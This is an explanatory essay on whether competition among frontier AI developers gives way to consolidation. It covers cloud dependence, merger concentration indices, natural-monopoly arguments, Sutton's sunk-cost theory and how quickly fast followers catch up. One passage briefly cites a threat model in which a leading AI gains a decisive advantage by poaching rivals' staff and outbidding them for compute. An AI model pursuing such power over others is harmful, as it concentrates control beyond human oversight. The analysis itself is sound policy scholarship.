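# Whether competition among AI developers gives way to consolidation: cloud partnerships, acquisitions and state-backed projects

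## What consolidation means and why it matters to forecasts of AI

Consolidation in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry is a fall in the number of developers that can act independently of one another. Mergers are the familiar cause, but a developer can also lose its independence to a supplier, a rival that hires away its staff, an agreement with competitors or a government. The subject mainly concerns frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the best available level of capability. As of December 2026, several companies in the United States and China fit that description and compete closely. The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that a developer offering the best quality for a given price typically holds that position for only a few months.

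Whether this competition lasts matters to forecasts of AI's effects because some forecasters expect competition to keep any one company or country from becoming dominant.

### The argument for dispersed power

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett developed much of the argument behind that expectation in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which they wrote as researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. They argued against the view, common among the heads of AI companies, that AI will change the world chiefly by doing scientific research.

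Erdil and Barnett start from the small contribution of research and development (R&D) to past growth. Between 1988 and 2022, US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. In official statistics, privately financed R&D accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett estimate that public R&D contributed about the same, which brings R&D's share to about a fifth. Growth in the stock of machines, buildings and other capital accounts for around half. The economy spends more on labour than on any other input. By their figures, 1% more labour raises US output by about 0.6%, probably five times the effect of 1% more R&D. So a developer seeking revenue does better to sell AI that can do ordinary office work than AI that can do exceptional research.

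They also don't expect AI to master research before everything else. Of the 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that six need only abstract reasoning. The others involve work like handling tissue samples, running instruments or directing long studies. An AI that could do the whole job could also do most other jobs, and would probably have taken over many of them by then.

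AI research might be an exception. If a company's models could improve their own software, the company might pull far ahead of its rivals without adding chips, and outsiders might see little sign of it. Erdil and Barnett think this unlikely, because research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need more chips. How soon a shortage of chips would slow progress depends on how easily one input can replace the other. If the two were only as interchangeable as labour and capital in US manufacturing, the feedback loop would die out before software became ten times as efficient. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, and this is probably the weakest part of the case.

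None of this depends on doubting what AI will be able to do. Barnett said in the forum discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that he expected AI to eventually match or exceed people in virtually every domain. Tamay Besiroglu ran Epoch AI with Erdil before the two launched a company that aims to automate all work. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that talk of an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion.

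From here it is a short way to a conclusion about power. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all others combined, and the argument that nobody will get one runs roughly as follows:

1. Most of AI's value comes from ordinary work across the whole economy.
2. To earn that value, developers have to sell AI widely and in plain view, long before it has transformative effects.
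3. Buyers want AI that fits their own business, so millions of separate agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) do the work.
4. Several independent suppliers compete to provide those agents, and none of them can cut the others off.
5. Capability and income therefore spread across many actors, and no single one can overcome the rest.

Erdil and Barnett focus mostly on the value of ordinary work and how widely AI will spread, and largely take competition among suppliers for granted. In a recorded conversation, Barnett suggests that freely available models might limit what AI companies can charge, and Erdil replies that one should "expect competition between companies anyway". That may well be right, but it is an assumption about the industry, and broad automation does not guarantee it. Electricity reaches nearly every home in a city, often through a single local network.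 Similarly, a million businesses could each use their own AI agent while every agent ran on one company's models, on terms that company could change overnight.

Barnett intends the picture of millions of agents to describe the medium term, including the period when growth starts to accelerate. Barnett allows that, over a longer period, economies of scale and better communication among AIs might produce organisations unlike any that people have built.

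*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026), which also leans towards a world of many AIs, shows the dependence on numbers more clearly. To pull away, a leader's AI must double in capability in much less time than the nearest rival needs to catch up. Beren thought this would be hard in a close race, since training a successor was taking three to six months. Even a leader strong enough to beat any one rival could still lose to several acting together. This second safeguard requires several rivals, each free to join a coalition, regardless of what a leader might be able to do with its lead.

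### Who the developers are and whose machines they use

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, and training sets them. Chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the parameters a little at a time to improve the model's output. This takes months, and the developer pays for it before having anything to sell. A frontier training run already cost hundreds of millions of dollars when the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* described the business some years ago. Running the finished model, called inference, is a separate expense that grows with use, because every answer takes some computing and an agent working through a long task takes a great deal.

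Compute is the capacity both activities use. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used data-centre chip) that would do the same work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A cloud provider is a company that rents out compute at scale.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists five American organisations as the largest frontier developers. The table gives the source of each one's compute, according to an Epoch AI guide to chip ownership.

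| Developer | Whose compute it uses |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents nearly all of it, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | Rents nearly all of it, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Google DeepMind | Presumably mostly that of its parent, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Presumably mostly that of its parent, Meta, which has also signed deals to rent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Owned most of its own before SpaceX acquired it |

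China has its own AI developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the OECD found that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from either the United States or China.

So two of the industry's best-known companies rent their compute from members of a small group. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* ("hyperscalers" are the largest data-centre companies). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google alone held about a quarter of the world total. All five companies except Meta are major cloud providers.

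### Five routes to fewer independent developers

The plainest route to consolidation is ownership. One company buys another, or the two merge, and a single management decides what both will build. If the buyer is itself a frontier developer, the purchase leaves one fewer of them. SpaceX's purchase of xAI changed the developer's owner and name but did not combine two of the five organisations in the table.

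A developer can also keep its shareholders, name and products and still depend on a supplier, because without compute it can neither train its next model nor serve its existing customers. The Brookings analysis *From open internet to open intelligence* warns that a company that controls access to computing power can determine whose models compete. Google, for example, is one of Anthropic's two main suppliers and, through Google DeepMind, one of its main rivals. That alone does not give Google control, because Anthropic also rents from Amazon, and a cloud provider that restricted a large customer's access would lose revenue. A supplier's control depends on how quickly the developer could move its work elsewhere and whether anyone else had capacity to spare.

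Specialists who can train a frontier model are also scarce, and a rival with enough money can hire them away. In a hire-and-license deal, a large company hires a start-up's key staff and pays to use its technology without buying the company. The start-up survives, perhaps with a product and plenty of money, but it may no longer be able to build a competitive model. Beren lists poaching staff and outbidding rivals for compute among the ways a leading AI might thwart its competitors, but doubts that either would work within the few months a close race allows. That time limit doesn't apply to companies that have several years to use these tactics.

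Rivals may also agree to limit what they do. The agreement might fix prices, which would harm customers, or slow the development of dangerous systems, which many people would welcome. Either way, each company gives up some freedom to act alone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is one of the two US agencies that review mergers. In September 2026 its chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law so that they can agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

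The remaining route to consolidation is state direction. A government might merge several developers into one national project, or leave them as separate companies and decide what each may train and whom it may supply. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines the single-project version for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). The paper rejects the idea that centralisation is inevitable and tentatively judges that it would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

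An acquisition usually leaves a public trace and often reduces the number of separately named developers. Consolidation can also happen without either effect, as when a supplier gains a hold over a developer, half the developer's researchers leave, or the developer accepts a shared limit on training or starts taking instructions from a ministry. The company still operates under its own name in these cases, so anyone counting names will count it. A better test is whether the developer could train a model that its supplier, its competitors or its government did not want, and bring that model to market.

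### Putting a number on concentration

Competition authorities use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) as a standard measure of market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, as the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* explains. A market of many small firms scores close to zero, and a market with only one firm scores 100², or 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when firms become fewer or more unequal in size.

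If five firms each hold 20% of a market, each contributes 20², or 400, to the index, for a total of 2,000. If two of them merge and keep all their customers, the merged firm contributes 40², or 1,600, while the other three still contribute 400 each, so the index rises by 800 to 2,800. In general, when firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*.

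US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, they presume a merger illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves either the index above 1,800 or the merged firm with more than 30% of the market. The merger in the example would be presumed illegal on both grounds, though the companies could try to rebut the presumption with evidence.

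These thresholds are strict. A market of five equal firms exceeds 1,800 before any merger, while one of six equal firms, at 1,667, falls just below. In a market above the threshold, a firm with a 20% share reaches the 100-point limit by buying a rival with 2.5%. *M&A Review in the AI Era* (ACT | The App Association, 2026) notes that the guidelines outlasted the administration that wrote them. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reports that the FTC applies them to AI, and that one of its lawyers said they help in judging mergers in such a volatile field.

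The index is hard to apply to frontier developers because the result depends on whether the market includes Chinese models and whether shares are measured by revenue, users or compute. Market-share data are also difficult to obtain, as the OECD notes. Where shares are hard to measure, the US Department of Justice allows the agencies to count significant competitors instead, which brings back the problem of counting names. Hughes Hubbard's *Federal Agencies Publish Updated Merger Guidelines Formalizing Heightened Antitrust Scrutiny* notes that the guidelines provide for separate review of partial ownership and minority stakes.

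Suppose that two of the five equal firms rent all their compute from the parent company of a third. Their sales have not changed, so the index stays at 2,000. If the three firms acted as one company, their combined share would be 60% and the index would be 60² + 20² + 20², or 4,400. Where effective concentration falls between those two figures depends on how long the contracts run, what the supplier may withhold, and whether the two firms could rent compute elsewhere.

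## The view that the economics of large models favour a few firms

The example of five equal firms assumes that the market can support five. Several economists and lawyers doubt that the market for frontier AI can. They think most developers will eventually leave or sell their businesses, even if nobody breaks the law and no government intervenes, because training a leading model is so expensive and serving one more customer costs very little.

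Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, made an early version of the case in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could, such as piped water in a town. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek applied the argument to foundation models, the large models trained on broad data that underlie products like ChatGPT. Writing when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, they concluded that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, with intense competition only among weaker ones. Narechania and Sitaraman extended the case to the whole supply chain in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The same year, Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk of RAND, a US research institute, listed criteria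 for natural monopoly in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*.

Some of these authors have since softened their position. When Korinek and Vipra wrote *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4. The two economists described fierce competition and wrote that economies of scale "may" bring concentration later. *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, a handout for a later interview with Narechania, refers to a natural monopoly or a natural oligopoly (a market with room for only a few firms).

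Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that all this work came before cheap open-weight models such as those of China's DeepSeek (which anyone can download and run). It also came before the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These changes weaken some parts of the case more than others.

### Paying for training once or twice

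Economists define natural monopoly by the shape of a cost function, C(Q), which gives the lowest cost of producing a quantity Q. Costs are subadditive if

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

however one divides the total between two firms. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and answering a query costs half a cent. One developer serving everybody pays for training once. Two developers of equally good models pay for it twice and answer the same number of queries between them, so together they spend exactly $1 billion more. How much that matters depends on the size of the market.

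| Queries answered | Average cost, one developer | Average cost, two developers | Extra cost of having two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1.5 cents | 2.5 cents | 67% |
| 1 trillion | 0.6 cents | 0.7 cents | 17% |
| 10 trillion | 0.51 cents | 0.52 cents | 2% |

Costs are subadditive in every row, so the market is always a natural monopoly by the strict definition. But in the last row, a second developer could cover its extra cost by offering a slightly better service. Average cost falls as the market grows whether there is one developer or two, and the gap between the two cases almost closes. *AI and the Economy* (2026) is therefore too quick to infer a natural tendency towards concentration from falling average costs.

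Goldstein and Salib's main reply is that natural monopoly depends on the ratio of fixed costs to demand. They put OpenAI near the middle row, with perhaps $1 billion to train GPT-5 and $5 billion to serve its users, against more than $10 billion in revenue. Narechania had conceded a similar point about ordinary software, whose fixed costs are small compared with those of a power plant and an electric grid. McNish (2026) also criticises the definition itself, arguing that natural monopoly has become a "unicorn", possible in theory but absent from the real world, and proposes a five-part test to replace it.

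Another of Goldstein and Salib's arguments is less convincing. They compare a developer to a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once the factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build another factory as cheaply as the first firm could. A trained model has no such capacity limit, because its owner can copy it onto as many chips as the owner can rent without paying for training again.

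Competition on price can drive firms out of a market, though lower costs for a single firm don't do so by themselves. If two developers sell identical models, each can win customers by undercutting the other until the price falls to half a cent a query. That price covers the cost of answering but leaves both developers $1 billion out of pocket. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the industry was close to it in late 2024, when many observers noted that prices barely covered running costs.

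This trap arises only if the products are much alike, so the RAND list includes product homogeneity among its criteria. Frontier models were very similar by one measure. In November 2024, on a popular ranking based on users' ratings of competing answers, the top model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-ranked model.

Korinek and Vipra see a precedent in the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered and competed at a loss for years. Then the losses became unsustainable, and the few survivors began to charge monopoly prices. If AI is following the same course, today's competition will give way to consolidation, and falling prices are not evidence against that. Goldstein and Salib emphasize OpenAI's price cut from $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for its o3 model to $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. The OECD also found that prices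 had declined, but still judged that the structure of AI markets creates significant risks for competition.

A better indicator would be whether each model earns back its training cost before a newer one replaces it. Goldstein and Salib think developers' losses come mostly from spending on research and growth, rather than from earlier models failing to earn back their training costs. If they are right, developers are not yet in the price trap, though they would still depend on investors to fund the next model.

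### When a bigger market brings bigger budgets

The table does not reflect that developers have responded to a growing market by spending more on training. If the market reaches 10 trillion queries but a competitive model by then costs $10 billion to train, a second developer adds 17% to total costs, the same percentage as in a market a tenth of the size.

The economist John Sutton explained this pattern in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money that a firm can't get back by leaving the market. Sutton called sunk costs exogenous where technology fixes the amount. A salt producer, for example, needs a plant of a certain size, and a better plant won't make people prefer its salt. The costs are endogenous where a firm chooses how much to spend on research or advertising to make its product more attractive. A bigger market has room for more firms if sunk costs are exogenous,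 but if they are endogenous, the existing firms raise their budgets as the market grows and a newcomer has to match them.

In a simple version of Sutton's model, buyers spend a total of S and look for the most quality per dollar. N identical firms first choose their quality and then compete on volume, and each earns a profit of S/N² before fixed costs. If the fixed cost F is given, firms enter until S/N² = F, so N = √(S/F), and a market four times as large holds twice as many firms.

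Now let F depend on quality, so that raising quality by 1% raises the fixed cost by β%. Each firm keeps improving its product until a further improvement would cost more than it earned, which happens when βF = 2S(N − 1)²/N³. Entry still continues until F = S/N². Putting the two conditions together gives

(N − 1)²/N = β/2.

The number of firms does not depend on the size of the market, S. If the market were ten times as large, each firm's budget would be ten times as large, and the market would still support the same number of firms.

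In Sutton's model, the number of firms a market holds depends on how much it costs to improve quality. If doubling quality takes ten times the spending, β is about 3.3 and the market holds three firms. If it takes a hundred times the spending, the market holds five. More firms can compete when quality is expensive because outspending a rival brings so little advantage. Goldstein and Salib stress that doubling a model's performance requires several orders of magnitude more compute, which is a reason to expect several frontier developers rather than one. But buyers may not value performance the way a benchmark measures it, since a model that finishes a job can be worth many times more than one that nearly finishes it. Nobody has a reliable figure for β.

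*Concentrating Intelligence* comes closest to this reasoning among the works on AI. Korinek and Vipra observe that rising investment requirements reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, while market growth increases it. They say it is unclear whether investment requirements or the market will grow faster. They treat the two as competing trends, whereas in Sutton's theory market growth causes investment requirements to rise. If Sutton's theory fits AI, the technology's usefulness is a much weaker reason to expect that the market will have room for everyone.

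Korinek and Vipra cite figures showing that spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripled every year over about 15 years, which is broadly consistent with the theory. The rise of Elon Musk's xAI also fits. The company reached the top three on the ranking within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that the market is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". The theory would be in doubt if the industry's revenue grew many times over and the number of frontier developers grew with it.

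Sutton's result sets a lower limit on concentration, and mergers could push concentration well above it. The result assumes that every developer can buy the same quality for the same money, and that nobody can sell a near-copy of a leading model without paying for most of the research. Fast followers, which match a leading model some months later at lower cost, cast the most doubt on the second assumption.

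### One model for many trades

In many research-heavy industries, small firms can protect themselves by specialising. A company that makes the best heart valves doesn't have to outspend one that makes the best scanners. Specialising protects AI developers less, because the same general-purpose model can plan a holiday and find errors in computer code. Vipra and Korinek expect foundation models to have very large economies of scope, meaning that one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. A developer that sells to hospitals, law firms and programmers spreads its training costs over all of them, while a specialist has to recover its training costs from one industry.

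If this mechanism is strong, general models should displace specialised ones even in the specialists' own fields, at a similar or lower price. But Vipra and Korinek point out that fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a particular business, works best with data that the business already holds. An AI developer may find it hard to replace a shoe manufacturer, for example, because it lacks the manufacturer's production records. This protects the developer's customers but does little for rival developers, since the manufacturer can fine-tune whichever general model is best.

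### Feedback from user data

Search engines and social networks became dominant partly because each new user made them better for the next. Werbach argued in *Regulating the Feedback Effect* (2020) that machine learning would strengthen this effect, since more data produces better models, in addition to the usual economies of scale. Narechania similarly argued that the first product on the market collects data from real customers before any competitor can.

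OpenAI had a large lead in users in 2024, yet Anthropic briefly took the top place in the rankings in March and Google DeepMind took it in August. If the feedback loop from user data were strong, the developer with the most users would have pulled ahead, and developers with few users couldn't have caught it whatever they spent. Korinek and Vipra accept that data from users is not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that such a loop can even help the firm that is behind. If each additional batch of data adds less than the last, a firm with few users gains more from each new user than the leader does. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) calls competition authorities' worries about data unjustified and warns that acting on them early could itself harm competition.

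Reasoning models have weakened the loop again. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment, checks its results and adjusts towards whatever worked. Goldstein and Salib argue that progress therefore depends less on large amounts of human text than on how many good environments a developer's engineers can build. That is a fair answer to the argument from user data, but it doesn't answer Sutton's argument. Building an environment is exactly the kind of cost he described, because the developer chooses how much to spend, pays once however many customers it has, and gets a better product.

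Users can also protect a leader simply by staying with it. Korinek and Vipra expect habit to make it "vastly more difficult" for a competitor to win customers away, although a ChatGPT user gains no significant direct benefit from other people joining. If customers stay even after a rival becomes clearly better or cheaper, the leader keeps the income that pays for its next model and has time to catch up.

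### Scarce chips and staff

Sutton's firms can buy anything they can afford, but AI developers sometimes can't get what they need even when they have the money. Vipra and Korinek argue that the first companies to arrive secure the available chips and specialists, and that later ones pay more and have to obtain both at once. The two shortages reinforce each other. Engineers prefer to work where there is enough compute to build leading models and where other good engineers already are, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them away from a market leader. New specialists take years to train, and fewer people may be left to train them. According to Korinek and Vipra, 73% of people with AI doctorates went into industry in 2022, up from 21% in 2004.

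The supply of chips was even more concentrated. One estimate from February 2024 gave Nvidia 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training.

A general shortage of chips or skilled staff raises costs for leaders and newcomers alike, so it leads to consolidation only if it affects newcomers more. Evidence of this would be a well-financed entrant that failed because it could not get chips or hire a team, while established developers kept expanding.

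Scarcity also attracts new supply, because high profits encourage other firms to make chips. Goldstein and Salib describe Google's own processors as a challenge to Nvidia's near-monopoly. Nvidia has also had reason to keep its customers from becoming too powerful. Vipra and Korinek report that it gave newer cloud companies like CoreWeave preferential access to its chips, which made the cloud market more competitive. They also expected developers behind the frontier to find engineers and compute much more easily. Scarcity of this kind would produce a few leaders with many competitors close behind, and the leaders' advantage would last only until supply caught up.

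### Control of the layers above and below

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When they wrote, asking ChatGPT for a joke used all four. The application passed the request to GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. They found the chip layer extremely concentrated and the cloud layer dominated by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

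A vertically integrated company, which operates in neighbouring layers of the industry, can use its position in one layer to gain an advantage in another. It can charge rival developers more for compute, make them wait for it, or put its own model into software that people already use. By 2023 Microsoft was charging $30 per user a month for AI in its office programs, and Google planned to charge the same, which Vipra and Korinek called a possible sign of an emerging duopoly. Owning data can give a company a similar advantage. Google and Meta train models on material from their own platforms, while data-rich companies have been restricting the automated programs that collect such material for other developers.

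Even if the market for models is not a natural monopoly and has room for ten developers, it might lose most of them if the owners of the cloud favoured their own. Goldstein and Salib analyse the market for models separately because they consider the effects of integration across layers hard to predict. Their rebuttal therefore does not address this argument. Open-weight models only partly solve the problem, since a company that downloads one for free still needs chips to run it. Narechania and Sitaraman regard open-source development as an imperfect substitute for other competition.

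Integration can also benefit customers. A single owner may charge less than separate companies that each add a profit margin. Integration can also avoid disputes in which one company makes a specialised investment and another exploits its dependence to demand better terms. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* similarly weighs the risk that firms extend their power from one layer to the next against factors that might reduce it. Owning both a cloud and a model is therefore not enough to show harm to competition. Stronger evidence would be that the company gives rival developers worse terms than its own, or that customers use a weaker model because it came with their email.

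### AI that speeds up its owner's research

Korinek and Vipra add a feedback loop that older digital platforms never had, in which a developer's models speed up work on their successors. In 2024 Google announced that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. In the extreme case, where a model can improve itself without human help, Korinek and Vipra expect the leader to pull further and further ahead of its competitors and become a large monopoly. They were more cautious in their 2023 paper, arguing that even in that case only incumbents that invested still more in research, production, marketing and distribution would gain a lasting advantage.

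A growing lead would also change the result of Sutton's model, in which several firms survive because each can buy the same quality for the same money. If the leader's own AI makes its research cheaper, a rival with an equal budget gets less for it, and the market may have room for only one firm.

The loop depends on two conditions. First, further progress must not become difficult too quickly, though the shortage of chips for experiments that Erdil and Barnett emphasise could make it so. Second, the leader must keep its advantage to itself. Once it sells its best model, competitors can use that model in their own research, which is why Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' most capable tools. They would also require companies to share research results, subject to safety concerns.

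If the loop is operating, rivals should take longer to match each successive generation of the leader's models. The OECD's finding that leaders keep their position for only a few months suggests otherwise, but it covers models on the market, not any that a developer keeps for its own use.

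## The view that the field stays open to challengers

A developer can make money without ever leading. If the best model loses its place within months, a challenger can aim for the level the leader has already reached and charge less. Goldstein and Salib rest most of their case against natural monopoly on such fast followers. They argue that building the world's best model is enormously expensive, but building one just as good six months later is cheap and will probably stay cheap, so nobody can charge monopoly prices for long.

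Others share this conclusion. Barnett (2026), a law scholar (not the Matthew Barnett who expects broad automation), sees "little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage", since large platforms compete with each other and with specialised developers. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, argues that predictions of monopoly go further than the evidence supports. Both mainly describe the current market. Korinek and Vipra agree that competition is fierce but think it could fade, so present competition is limited evidence that the field will stay open. Goldstein and Salib's argument matters more here because it gives reasons to expect competition to last.

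An earlier paper, *Competition Between AI Foundation Models* (Schrepel and Pentland, 2023), reached a less certain conclusion. It listed techniques that let developers use smaller models or less data. In one, a model looked things up in a database as it wrote, and its developers said it matched models 25 times larger. But leading models remained expensive to train and run, and Schrepel and Pentland wrote that "we cannot currently conclude whether costs will contribute to market concentration".

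### Costs, revenue and new entrants

Goldstein and Salib find that the cost of training is small compared with the revenue it brings in. The sums have since grown a great deal. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put the company's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August. The compute spending includes the cost of serving customers, so the fixed part is smaller than $40 billion.

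The ratio therefore still looks healthy, as Goldstein and Salib would expect. But the bill has grown about ninetyfold in three years while revenue rose sharply, which is the pattern in Sutton's theory. A healthy ratio at Anthropic doesn't help a newcomer match that bill.

Goldstein and Salib also point to OpenAI and Anthropic, which entered the field and overtook Google. In 2017 Google had looked like the obvious future monopolist, since it had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had the money and data centres to exploit it. The example shows that an early technical lead can be lost, though both entrants began when a leading model cost far less to train.

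Differences between products also help keep the field open. Some users find Claude's manner less irritating than ChatGPT's, and one model may write better code while the other solves more maths problems. If customers will pay for both, the developers are less exposed to the price war that is likely when products are identical.

### How long a follower has to wait

Better methods and data steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Goldstein and Salib use an estimate that the requirement halves every eight months. If the price of compute stays the same, matching a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. They compare this to a nineteenth-century railway whose rivals could lay the same track at a cost that halved every eight months.

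With a halving time of *h* months, a follower that has a fraction *f* of the leader's original budget must wait

t = h × log₂(1/f)

months before it can afford to match the leader's model. For a tenth of the budget, that is 8 × 3.32, or about 27 months. The result is awkward for Goldstein and Salib. To arrive only six months later at their rate of progress, a follower would need about 60% of the leader's budget, which is hardly cheap.

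Newer estimates are more favorable to this view. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the fast end, estimating that the compute needed halves every two months. The range had not narrowed by August, when *The Closing Window* (2026) cited estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

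A tenfold yearly fall cuts the follower's wait from 27 months to 12. The wait shortens again if the follower's budget grows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, better methods multiply its effect by *a*, and the follower always has a fraction *f* as much compute. The follower is then behind by the time the leader took to grow by a factor of 1/*f*, which in years is

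L = log(1/f) / log(g × a).

The last column of the table uses this formula with *g* = 5 and *f* = 1/10.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost of a $1 billion model after two years | Wait with a fixed budget of $100 million | Lag if both developers' compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of the range) | $250 million | 40 months | 12 months |
| 2.8× (halving every eight months) | $125 million | 27 months | 10 months |
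| 10× (best guess) | $10 million | 12 months | 7 months |
| 50× (high end of the range) | $400,000 | 7 months | 5 months |

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could therefore plausibly stay about seven months behind, provided that it keeps that ratio. If its compute stayed fixed while the leader's grew fivefold a year, it would fall roughly another five months behind each year, even at the tenfold rate. Following costs less than leading at any given time, but it gets more expensive every year. When a leading model costs $10 billion, a follower with a tenth of that budget must spend $1 billion, as much as the leader itself once spent.

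Models at a given level of capability become cheaper to run over time, as well as to train. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given score on a benchmark (a standard test) falls fivefold to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms account for about threefold of that. Many customers may not need the best models for everyday work. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

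### DeepSeek V3 and its $5 million

Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported a training cost of just over $5 million. GPT-4, a weaker model that led the field in 2023, cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. By the figures Goldstein and Salib cite, the cost fell about twentyfold in 21 months, halving about every five months, though they describe the change as a tenfold saving in a year.

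V3 also came close to a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months old. V3 reached 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5 on four benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues combined into one score. By the time V3 came out, though, OpenAI had previewed o1, its first reasoning model and the start of its next generation.

Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis objected that the $5 million figure excludes the cost of the research DeepSeek needed to find such a cheap method. Goldstein and Salib accept this but reply that OpenAI's published training cost omits the same kind of spending. Their reply is fair if the question is how the two models' final training runs compare in cost.

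They add that, with the research done, anyone can now build a model as good as V3 for about $5 million. This is true but not very useful, because anyone can download V3. To stay in business, a follower has to keep matching new models, which requires a research programme. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. The $5 million covers only repeating a known method, and DeepSeek spends a good deal more than that each year.

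### Why followers arrive sooner than the arithmetic predicts

Even at the fastest rate in the table, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be five months behind. Yet Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In its data, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored almost as well as GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

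At the tenfold rate of progress, a developer with about 27% of the leader's compute should lag by four months. A follower with the same lag but only 10% of the compute must be getting nearly three times the usual result from each chip, unless the benchmarks overstate its performance.

Better research is unlikely to explain how a small developer keeps up with larger ones. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from Epoch AI, acknowledges that a shortage of compute may push small developers towards risky ideas that save it. But testing ideas takes compute too, and the transformer came from Google and the first reasoning models from OpenAI. Some of the best ideas also help large developers most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and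 training data. The benefit of both grows with scale. In one comparison, the transformer cut the compute needed about sixfold in a small experiment and 26-fold in an experiment thirty times larger.

Copying published or rumoured methods explains more of how challengers catch up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less compute. Followers who know that a method works can avoid spending money on approaches that don't. But a new training run may take three months, during which the leader keeps improving its own models, and leaders can copy open models just as easily.

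Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs, for example from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI. They also move from challengers to the leading developers, often for more money. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. These moves may speed up the whole field, but there is little reason to think they help challengers more than leaders.

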